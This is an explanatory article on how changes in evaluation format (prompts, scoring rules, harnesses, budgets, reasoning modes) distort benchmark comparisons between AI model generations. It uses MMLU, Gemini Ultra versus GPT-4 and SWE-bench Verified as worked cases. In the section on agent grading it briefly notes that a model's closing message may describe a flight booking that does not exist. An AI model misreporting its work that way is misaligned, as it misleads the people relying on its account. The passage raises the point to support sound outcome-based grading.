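# Comparing AI models across generations when the evaluation format has changed

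## What an evaluation format is and how a change in it distorts a comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. The score is usually the share of tasks the model completed correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, often beside those of its predecessor, and readers take the difference as the progress between the two generations.

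The evaluation format is everything about a test other than the model and the tasks. It often changes between two releases, even when the benchmark keeps the same name. A developer may have added a web search tool, switched on a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, raised the spending limit per task or changed the rule for awarding a point. The difference between the two models' scores then combines the effect of the new model with the effect of the new format.

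### From task to score

In the simplest test of a language model, a program sends the model a question and checks the reply against a known answer. Tests of agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, have more parts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names them. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. During the trial, the software around the model, called a harness, sends it prompts, gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when the run ends. The trial produces a transcript, the full record of the run, and an outcome, the final state of the environment. A grader turns these into a score. If the task was to book a flight, the grader looks for a reservation in the database, because the model's closing message may describe a booking that does not exist. The benchmark score is the average over trials and tasks,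 and it always measures the model and the harness together.

The format has eight main parts, and testers have to choose a version of each.

| Part of the format | Example of two versions |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question, or the question plus an instruction to think step by step |
| Answer form | The letter of one of four options, or an answer in the model's own words |
| Harness | A minimal loop around a command line, or a full coding product |
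| Tools | None, or web search and a code interpreter |
| Reasoning mode | An immediate answer, or a high reasoning effort (the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers) |
| Token budget | 10 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, or 100 million |
| Interface | A generic connection that works with many providers, or the developer's own |
| Scoring rule | Credit for one success in three attempts, or only for three out of three |

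No authority sets these choices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards institute NIST released for comment in 2026, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each program used a different prompt, and the default temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, ranged from 0 to 1.

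In that case the choice hardly mattered. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on one open model and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could produce with so few questions. In other cases, such a choice can decide the result. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested an early open model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on school science questions. It scored 72.4% when they evaluated it on the text of the answers and 26.5%, close to chance with four options, when it had to choose a letter. On similar tests they traced such low scores to a failure to follow the lettered format, so the lower score is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of science.

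Budget, interface and scoring rule can matter as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites cyberattack simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on a customer-service test between its own programming interface and the generic one. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has a 98% chance of passing if the scoring rule requires at least one success in three attempts, and a 42% chance if it requires three successes in a row.

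### The four cells of a comparison

Suppose an old model and a new one can each be evaluated in two formats, A and B. Y(new,B) is the new model's score in format B, and the other three scores are written the same way.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Y(old,A) | Y(old,B) |
| New model | Y(new,A) | Y(new,B) |

When a format has changed between releases, the public usually sees only two of these cells: Y(old,A) from the earlier announcement and Y(new,B) from the later one. The format effect is the change in one model's score when only the format changes, so each row of the table has its own. To see what the published gap contains, add and subtract the missing score of the old model in the new format:

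Y(new,B) − Y(old,A) = [Y(new,B) − Y(old,B)] + [Y(old,B) − Y(old,A)]

The gap is the model difference in format B plus the format effect on the old model. Adding and subtracting Y(new,A) instead gives a second split of the same gap:

Y(new,B) − Y(old,A) = [Y(new,A) − Y(old,A)] + [Y(new,B) − Y(new,A)]

The difference between the new model's score in format B and the old model's score in format A also equals the model difference in format A plus the format effect on the new model. Both equations hold for any four scores, but they can give different values for the model difference and the format effect.

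Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, supply a real case with all four cells filled. They ran several models ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses: R2E-Gym, and a minimal one of their own named nano-agent. Let DeepSWE-preview stand for the old model and Devstral-2 for the new one. (They are not successive versions of one model, so "old" and "new" are only labels here.)

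| | R2E-Gym (A) | nano-agent (B) | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview ("old") | 34.4% | 31.4% | −3.0 |
| Devstral-2 ("new") | 34.9% | 63.5% | +28.6 |
| Model difference | +0.5 | +32.1 | |

A reader who knew only the 34.4% and the 63.5% would see a gap of 29.1 points. Both equations correctly split that gap into a model difference and a format effect. The first gives a model difference of 32.1 points and a format effect of −3.0, so the new model looks much better and the change of harness slightly narrowed the gap. The second gives a model difference of half a point and a format effect of 28.6, so nearly all the progress came from the harness.

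### When one correction is not enough

The interaction is the difference between the two format effects:

[Y(new,B) − Y(new,A)] − [Y(old,B) − Y(old,A)]

In the example it is 28.6 − (−3.0) = 31.6 points. Subtracting the two model differences, 32.1 − 0.5, necessarily gives the same number.

If the interaction is near zero, the format effect is about the same for both models. A tester can then measure it on whichever model is available and subtract it from the published gap to get a model difference that holds in either format. If the interaction is large, a correction measured on the old model still gives the exact difference in format B, but that figure does not carry over to format A because the difference between the models depends on the format.

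Using a correction measured on a third model is riskier still. On the harder portion of the same science questions, Biderman and colleagues changed the scoring of several models from answer texts to lettered options. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, while Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4%. Applying Falcon's 14.3-point drop to Mistral would have predicted 35.8%, about half its actual score.

Some interactions depend partly on the scale of measurement. Suppose a better harness raises every model's odds of success by half. A model at 50% then moves to 60%, but a model at 95% moves only to 96.6%, because it was already close to 100%. The interaction is more than eight points when measured in percentage points but zero when measured in odds ratios. This is why statisticians often test for interactions on the logarithm of the odds. In the Falcon and Mistral case, changing the scale can't remove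 the interaction, because the two effects have opposite signs.

The same idea extends to more than two models and harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into a model effect, a harness effect, their interaction and the variation between repeated runs. The interaction for a model-harness pair is its average score minus the overall mean and the separate effects of its model and harness. It therefore depends on which other models and harnesses are compared. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), dropping one model from the comparison cut another model's interaction with the harness Goose from +4.62 to +1.92 points.

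The usual size of these interactions is unsettled. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of average effects across benchmarks was 5.2 times as wide for models as for harnesses. But its equation has no interaction term, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another could show little effect on average. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules and found a clear harness effect for two models and none for another, though its formal test of the interaction was only suggestive (p = 0.07). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested general assistant tasks, found strong statistical evidence of an interaction.

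*Harness or Model?* (2026) compared developers' own coding harnesses with a neutral one on 80 tasks and detected no average advantage and no difference between developers. For Opus 4.8, however, the harness effect was positive on one kind of work and negative on another, a difference of 32.7 points (95% interval 9.7 to 56.7). Harness effects can therefore be large on particular tasks even when the average is near zero, and a correction that works for one set of tasks or one model may not work for another.

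### Why testers change the format at all

Testers have good reasons to change formats, even though keeping every format frozen would avoid the problem. The strongest reason is that new models gain abilities an old format cannot use. OpenAI gives the example of compaction, a method of preserving the relevant context of a long run. GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's cyberattack exercises when the harness used compaction, so a harness without it would have understated the model's ability. An older model with no skill at using compacted context would gain little from the same upgrade. A format change made for this reason is therefore likely to create an interaction, because it helps the new model more than the old one.

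Tests also contain errors. Anthropic describes coding tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader expected a particular location. Correcting the grader changes the format. Dropping the task changes the set of tasks rather than the format, but it spoils a comparison with old scores in the same way. Testing software also becomes outdated. METR, an organisation that measures AI agents, replaced its Vivaria framework with Inspect and retested models in the new framework.

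Backfilling means running older models again in the new format, which fills the cell Y(old,B). It is possible only while the old model is available, and developers withdraw some models and never release others. Biderman and colleagues recount that the team behind the first Llama models had to copy scores for PaLM and Chinchilla from technical reports because outsiders had no access to either model. When the old model is unavailable, a tester can still run the new model in the old format if enough detail about that format survives. Otherwise, the tester can use statistical methods that link one test's scores to another's, but these methods have their own conditions.

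### Three questions that need different formats

Which cells matter depends on what the reader wants to know. A like-for-like comparison shows how two models compare under equal conditions. It uses the same tasks in the same format, so it stays within one column of the four-cell table. OpenAI's playbook proposes keeping tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. For coding, it suggests OpenAI's own open-source Codex CLI, which is convenient but needs testing for neutrality toward other developers' models.

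Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, and it may require a different harness for each model. In the example above, the two models score 34.4% and 63.5%, each with its better harness. The 29.1-point gap is misleading as a comparison under equal conditions, but it is the right measure of the difference between the models at their best, at least as far as two harnesses can show. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, they are only a lower bound on what the model can do.

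*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets limits on elicitation. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of a test but says scoring should always be comparable. It also says evaluators should tune their settings on tasks separate from those they report. Otherwise the tuning may fit the quirks of the test and raise the score without any gain in capability.

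A third question is how the product behaves when people use it. The evaluation format should match ordinary use, with the product's own prompts and tools, its usual reasoning effort, and its safeguards switched on. Neither a neutral harness nor the best possible one is suitable here, because a model can improve greatly in a laboratory harness and barely at all in the product, or the other way round.

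### Telling a format effect from chance

Scores move even when nothing in the format changes. A model's output is partly random, and any set of questions is a sample of those a tester might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard tools. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

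and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is 3.0 points and the interval about ±5.9, which is why Epoch AI could not read anything into its spread from 74% to 80%. The formula flatters tests whose questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. On one reading test Miller found a standard error three times as large once he allowed for the grouping.

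The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With 500 tasks and scores near 50%, that is 3.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps above about 6 points. When measuring a format effect, the tester can get a more precise estimate by comparing results task by task, because the same model attempts the same tasks in both formats. This removes much of the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.2 points. However, the tester needs the result for every task, and announcements of new models often give only totals.

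*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation when a model answers the same question again, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the test reduces only the prediction noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points even when the model, harness and tasks were unchanged. Devstral-2's jump of 28.6 points is far outside that range. DeepSWE-preview's loss of 3.0 points stands out from the noise in averages over ten runs, but a single run in each harness could easily have missed it.

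Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate differences between runs, and the setting is itself part of the format. In nano-agent, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% but hardly changed Devstral-2's.

Interactions are harder to detect than either kind of difference because an interaction combines four scores, each with its own error. If the four cells are independent and similarly precise, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a single score. *The Harness Is the Model* had 156 cases per cell and scores around 90%, so the standard error was about 2.4 points for one cell and 4.8 for an interaction between two models and two harnesses. A test of that size can easily miss a nine-point interaction if it doesn't pair results by case.

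## MMLU: one set of questions, several ways of asking

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including biology, law and history. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so guessing earns about 25%. A team at UC Berkeley created the test, and for several years developers reported an MMLU score for almost every new language model. The test requires no tools or long runs, but small choices by testers could still change a model's score by 15 points.

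This became public in 2023 through the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, which then led the ranking, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs that all produced an "MMLU score". Meta had adapted the Berkeley team's original code. The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI. Stanford had a third version in its HELM project.

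### What the model saw and what counted as its answer

All three programs showed the model five solved examples, then the new question, the options lettered A to D and the word "Answer:". The original code began the prompt with a line naming the subject. HELM kept that line and put "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's program left the line out and added the headings "Question:" and "Choices:".

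The scoring differed more. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and evaluators can turn those probabilities into an answer in several ways.

- The original code looked only at the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable of the four.
- HELM took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary and gave a point only if it was the correct letter. In Hugging Face's illustration the most probable token is the word "Zygote". HELM marks that wrong, while the original code can still give the point if the correct letter ranks highest among the four.
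- EleutherAI's program calculated the probability of each complete answer, the letter followed by its text, and took the highest.

To get the probability of a complete answer, the program adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to get lower totals. A tester can offset this by dividing the total by the number of tokens, which is another choice that can change the result.

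Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
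| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The models' rankings changed along with their scores. LLaMA 65B leads under the original code and HELM, but Falcon 40B leads under EleutherAI's program. Falcon 7B rises from last place under the original code to fifth under EleutherAI's program.

Moving from the original code to EleutherAI's lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 14.8 points and raised Falcon 7B's by 9.6. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38.2 points to 19.4. The measured improvement from LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 65B was 28.5 points with the original code and 14.6 with EleutherAI's, so no single correction could convert one set of scores into the other.

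EleutherAI's program differed in both wording and scoring, so these results can't fully separate their effects. Scoring is more likely the cause, because the original code and HELM also differ in wording, yet their scores are never more than 2.4 points apart. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain EleutherAI's program, later compared two common prompt styles on MMLU and again found effects in opposite directions. Switching from one style to the other lowered Mistral-7B's score from 58.6% to 48.3% and raised Falcon-7B's from 25.4% to 29.1%.

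EleutherAI settled the dispute by changing its program to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. Hugging Face could backfill the scores because the models were open.

The post left open which method was best. The original code gave strong models their highest or near-highest scores, but it may have helped weak models too much by ruling out every reply except four letters. It also needs the model's probabilities, which, as Biderman and colleagues point out, many developers' programming interfaces don't reveal. Testers using those interfaces have to let the model write a reply and then find the answer in the text. Reading the reply also suits models that reason before answering, because the probability of "B" straight after the question is a poor guide to what the model will choose after a page of thought. The usual format therefore changed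 along with the models, from comparing probabilities to reading generated text.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023, a few months after the leaderboard dispute, Google announced Gemini Ultra. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reported an MMLU score of 90.04% for the model, above the 89.8% that the test's creators had estimated for human experts. On its product page, Google compared this score, rounded to 90.0%, with GPT-4's 86.4% and noted that earlier models' results came from different prompting techniques.

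OpenAI got its reported GPT-4 score by putting five solved examples in the prompt and taking one answer per question. Google used a method it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought, in which the model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. If the share of chains that reach the most common answer exceeds a threshold, the program uses that answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives without reasoning. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions outside the test.

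The technical report, unlike the product page, has all four cells of the comparison.

| | Five examples (A) | 32 chains, routed (B) | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ("old") | 86.4% | 87.29% | +0.9 |
| Gemini Ultra ("new") | 83.7% | 90.04% | +6.3 |
| Model difference | −2.7 | +2.8 | |

Gemini's published lead was 90.04 − 86.4 = 3.6 points. With five examples for both models, Gemini trails by 2.7 points, and with routed chains for both it leads by about 2.8. Changing the format for both models therefore shifts the gap between them by 5.5 points (the interaction), more than the published lead. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain a shift this large, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the difference between two scores near 85% has a standard error of only about 0.4 points.

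In the five-example column, Google ran Gemini and OpenAI ran GPT-4, which weakens the comparison. An appendix to Google's paper *Gemini* gives results for both models from Google's own runs.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 84.2% | 84.0% | −0.2 |
| Majority of 32 chains | about 87.3% | 85.0% | about −2.3 |
| 32 chains, routed | 87.3% | 90.0% | +2.7 |

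Gemini's direct answers score almost the same here as with five examples, which suggests the format was similar. GPT-4's score is 2.2 points below OpenAI's reported score. The two models were about level when they answered directly, so much of Gemini's 2.7-point deficit may come from a difference between testers.

Most of Gemini's gain came from the routing. Let q be the share of questions on which the chains agree strongly enough. On those, routing and a plain majority vote give the same answer, so they can differ only on the rest:

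routed score − majority score = (1 − q) × (direct accuracy − majority accuracy, on the remaining questions)

The left side is 5 points for Gemini and about zero for GPT-4. If Gemini's chains fell short of the threshold on a quarter of the questions, the direct answers to those questions would have to be 20 points more accurate than the majority vote. Google's method corrected a weakness in Gemini's reasoning that GPT-4 did not share.

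The 2.8-point lead is a poor measure of each model's best performance, because Google devised the method and GPT-4 gained little from it. Within days, Microsoft Research reported 90.10% for GPT-4 with an extended version of its Medprompt prompting method, slightly above Gemini's score. The lead is also a poor guide to the product, since a chatbot doesn't normally answer a user's question 32 times and take a vote. The claim to have passed human experts also depended on the routing, because Gemini reached only 85.0% with a plain majority vote over the same number of chains.

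### Whether newer models still depend on the wording

Both episodes involve models from 2023, and the wording of a multiple-choice question now seems to matter much less. In the GPQA-Diamond test mentioned earlier, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. Each score had a standard error of 3.0 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 4.2 points and would have to exceed 8.3 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. The widest gap was 6 points, which is about what one would expect between the highest and lowest of four settings with the same true accuracy and independent errors of 3 points.

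This calculation slightly overstates the variation expected by chance, because every setting used the same 198 questions, so luck in choosing them cancels out of the comparison. The better evidence is that Epoch AI saw variation of this size when it repeated one implementation unchanged. Still, a test this small could miss a real prompt effect of 3 or 4 points.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, used a larger set of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Eight reasoning models answered them under three prompts. One asked for the answer, another described an expert tutor and prescribed a method, and the third asked for only a single letter. No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. A lack of significance doesn't show that scores are equal, so Ku also tested whether they agreed to within 2 percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus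 4 passed all nine of these comparisons. Two small models, which scored around 60%, passed none because their results varied too much for the test to be conclusive.

One of those small models shows how easily noise can be mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt. On a separate test of 77 questions, its scores under the three prompts were 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%, a statistically significant spread, but on the 1,037 questions they were 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

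Reasoning models are probably less sensitive to such prompt changes because they think before answering, whether or not the prompt tells them to. When Ku turned off thinking in the two models that allowed it, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. For these models, the reasoning mode matters far more than the prompt's wording.

Near-perfect scores also leave little room for wording to show an effect. GPT-5 got 98.8% under one prompt and 98.6% under another, while a small model got 56.7% and 57.9%. The small model's score changed six times as much in percentage points, but GPT-5's changed more in odds (a ratio of 1.17 against 1.05). GPT-5's difference amounts to two or three questions, however, and means nothing by itself. A fair test of whether models have become less sensitive to wording needs questions that new models still get wrong.

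A larger or newer model isn't necessarily more stable across prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review, cites results for the Llama 2 chat models in which the 70B version had a higher average score than the 7B version but also a larger standard deviation across prompts (0.156 versus 0.133). Among models that also read images, *Promptception* (2025) found that a 1B model was highly sensitive to wording, while 8B and 38B models were less sensitive and differed little from each other. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models are still sensitive to wording, and also to how a conversation is divided into turns, the output format a tester requests and the tools available.

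Some of the earlier sensitivity to the prompt also came from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and scored the results in two ways. When a program compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2, an open model, scored between 25% and 90% on a set of school science questions depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and a second language model judged it, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

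A language model judge might mask real differences, so Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of the answers, and the people largely agreed with the judge. On a mathematics test, scores from a conventional program that recognised equivalent expressions were about as stable as the judge's. But individual answers still changed, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For GPQA-Diamond, the human markers gave the same verdict under all 12 prompts on only 52% of the sampled questions.

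### Choosing an answer and writing one

Models' dependence on the options themselves has not faded in the same way. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with five ways of presenting the questions. Multiple-choice scores predicted free-text performance well as long as a model reasoned before it saw the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view scored well above their free-text results because they used information in the options. A model can, for example, work backwards from each candidate answer or discard those of the wrong size.

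*STEER-ME* (2025), a microeconomics benchmark, reports similar results. On questions about adding up consumer demand, answer options helped models that saw them while reasoning but made little difference when shown afterwards. Showing options afterwards could even do harm, because GPT-4o sometimes solved a problem in free text and then chose the wrong option when it had to match its result to one. In 78% of those cases, the option it chose was at least 10% away from the correct value, so the errors were not simply due to the options being too close together.

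Rankings survive the change of answer form better than levels do, at least among small models. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, turned four free-text benchmarks into multiple choice and compared the rankings of eight open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlations ran from 0.67 to 1.00. A cheaper method, which used only the probability of the correct answer and ignored the alternatives, worked for mathematics and reading but gave a correlation of −0.90 for factual knowledge, almost the reverse of the free-text ranking. None of the eight was a reasoning model of the kind that gains from seeing the options, so the result may not carry over to current systems. (Safety questions raise the same problem, because choosing a safe option is different from giving a safe answer.)

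Even the number of answer options can affect two generations differently. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared five options with eleven on 300 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by at most 2 points, depending on the instructions, while GPT-3.5's was between 3 and 12 points higher with five options. Switching from five options to eleven would therefore widen the newer model's lead by several points, even though neither model had changed. GPT-4o was less stable on simple story questions, where its accuracy moved by up to 7.7 points.

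### How falling sensitivity distorts comparisons between generations

New models are easier to compare with each other because they are less sensitive to how the questions are asked. Comparisons with an older generation depend more on the format, because the older models are still sensitive to it.

Let K be the score a model would get if the format cost it nothing, and L the points it loses because the format doesn't suit it. Its measured score is K − L, and the gap between two generations tested in the same format is

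Y(new) − Y(old) = (K(new) − K(old)) + (L(old) − L(new))

If the format lowers the newer model's score less than the older model's, the last bracket is positive and the gap between their scores overstates the gain in knowledge or skill, even in a like-for-like comparison.

*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models had the very simple task of labeling 100 short texts as positive or negative. The first version of the scoring program required the reply to match the label almost exactly. The second searched the same kind of reply for the label.

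| | Near-exact match (A) | Label found in reply (B) | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 58% | 91% | +33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| Model difference | +35 | +2 | |

The newer Llama leads by 35 points or by 2, depending on the evaluation format. With 100 texts, a 2-point gap is well within chance. Nearly all the apparent progress in judging sentiment came from the newer model being better at replying with only the label. That improvement is useful to anyone who builds software on the model, but a sentiment test is meant to measure how well the model judges sentiment.

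The table also shows why checking only the new model is not enough. Suppose a developer had published 58% for Llama 2 in format A and 93% for Llama 3.1 in format B. A careful reader might run Llama 3.1 in both formats, get 93% twice and decide that the change of format was harmless. That is true for Llama 3.1, but Llama 2 scores 91% in format B, which the reader could discover only by testing the old model. As new models grow less sensitive to format, checking them will more often show no difference, however much the format affected the older scores.

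Testers can address this by allowing for the older model's weaknesses when they backfill its scores. They can try several prompts, read the replies and check that the scoring recognises a correct answer in any form. If they can't do this, they can at least treat a score near the guessing rate as a possible format failure.

Other distortions also depend on a model's age. Multiple-choice tests may overstate the ability of new reasoning models, which gain more from seeing the answer options than their predecessors did. Hosting faults can instead lower a new model's score. Epoch AI compared the companies that host open models and found them noticeably worse at serving the recent GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3, with failed requests and replies that broke off early. Hosts usually fix such faults over time, so a model can score lower in its first week than it would a few months later.

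## SWE-bench Verified: how the test set-up changed from release to release

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs for an AI agent to repair. Through 2025 and into 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported scores on it for their new models. An MMLU question takes one prompt and one reply, but a repair can take dozens of steps, so the tester has more settings to choose. The three companies chose different settings, and Anthropic changed its settings with nearly every release.

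### How a repair earns a point

Each task starts from an issue, a user's report of a problem in one of twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. The agent gets the report and a copy of the code from before the fix, edits the files and submits the result. OpenAI, which selected the 500 tasks from a larger collection, describes two groups of hidden tests that decide the score. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. Tests in the second group already pass and must keep passing, which guards against edits that break other parts of the program. The agent gets the point only if both groups pass.

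*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that human reviewers expected about 90% of the bug-fixing tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. All the code is public, so models have probably seen much of it in training.

### Anthropic's settings from Claude 3.7 to Opus 4.7

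Anthropic runs SWE-bench Verified in its own simple harness. It designed an early version for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to leave as much control as possible to the model. Anthropic describes the later settings across separate launch posts and system cards, the long reports it publishes with its models.

| Model | Tasks | Tools | Reasoning | Effort setting | Runs averaged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
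| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor, planning tool | – | None yet | – | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 500 | Command line, file editor | Off | None yet | – | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the same two | Off | High | 5 | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Apparently the same two | On | Max | 25 | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Apparently the same two | On | Max | 5 | 87.6% |

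The first score comes from *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on those models. In *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic said it had dropped the planning tool, reported on all 500 tasks and left extended thinking (long reasoning before an answer) switched off. The next two scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.5 (2025) and for Opus 4.6 (2026), and the last comes from Steel.dev's public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*.

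Anthropic reported Opus 4.7 at maximum effort with default sampling settings, as it had Opus 4.6, so the only documented difference between the two set-ups is the drop from 25 runs to 5. The context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) may also have changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, while for Opus 4.6 Anthropic set the window separately for each test, up to a million tokens.

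Since o3-mini, OpenAI has reported scores on only 477 of the 500 tasks. Epoch AI attributes the omission of the other 23 to problems with computing infrastructure. OpenAI averaged o3-mini's score over four runs. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3, apparently on all 500 tasks, and gave the model a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting its answer.

### More runs and missing tasks

Averaging over more runs leaves the expected score where it was and only makes the result steadier. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the average of k runs varies with

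σ/√k

If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of ten identical runs differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average. The gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues therefore imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 2 points. The standard error is then 0.3 to 0.9 points for an average of 5 runs and 0.1 to 0.4 points for an average of 25. Anthropic's change from 5 runs to 25 made the score for Opus 4.6 more precise and no less comparable with the score for Opus 4.5.

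Anthropic also publishes "high compute" results, for which the model makes several attempts at each task. The harness discards any attempt that breaks the tests already visible in the project, and a scoring model picks the best of the rest. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 63.7% to 70.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Comparing the older model's high-compute score with the newer model's ordinary score would show a gain of 2.4 points, while comparing the older model's ordinary score with the newer model's high-compute score would show a gain of 16.5 points. The gain between the two ordinary scores is 9 points.

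A missing subset can shift a score, but only within limits that anyone can calculate. If a model scores s on n of the N tasks, its score on the full set must satisfy

ns/N ≤ full score ≤ (ns + N − n)/N

The lower limit assumes that the model would fail every missing task, and the upper limit that it would solve them all. For a score of 70% on 477 tasks, the score on all 500 lies between 66.8% and 71.4%. Whatever the score, the range is 4.6 points wide for OpenAI's subset and 2.2 points wide for the 489 tasks that Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model scored 63.7% on those tasks, so its score on all 500 lies between 62.3% and 64.5%. Brand and Denain give its score as 62.3%, the lower limit, so their figure presumably counts the 11 missing tasks as failures.

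The true score is likely to be well inside the window. If the model solves the 23 missing tasks at a rate r, its full score differs from the published score s by 0.046 × (r − s). A model that scored 70% on OpenAI's subset and would solve only half of the missing tasks would score 0.9 points lower on the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that documents its own runs of the benchmark, includes a direct check. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Removing those tasks from a published result for GPT-5 Mini changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

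OpenAI's 23 tasks may be harder overall than Epoch AI's 16, so the same check on OpenAI's subset could give a larger number. The choice of subset still matters little unless two models score within a point or two of each other, as the leading models often did by 2026.

### Changes that require another run

No such limits apply to the effect of a new tool or of reasoning, because either could affect any of the 500 tasks. To measure how much the planning tool changed the score, Anthropic would have had to run Claude 3.7 without it or Claude 4 with it.

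Anthropic did test Opus 4.5 both with and without extended thinking. The model averaged 80.9% over five runs without it and 80.6% over five runs with up to 64,000 thinking tokens. With a run-to-run standard deviation (σ) of 0.7 to 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 to 1.3 points, so the 0.3-point drop could easily be due to chance.

This run allows a nearly like-for-like comparison with Opus 4.6, which scored 80.84% with reasoning on. That is no improvement on the published 80.9% for Opus 4.5, and 0.2 points above the 80.6% from this run. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, so reasoning made little difference to this comparison. The settings were still not identical, because Opus 4.5 had a fixed thinking budget at high effort, while Opus 4.6 adjusted the length of its own reasoning at maximum effort.

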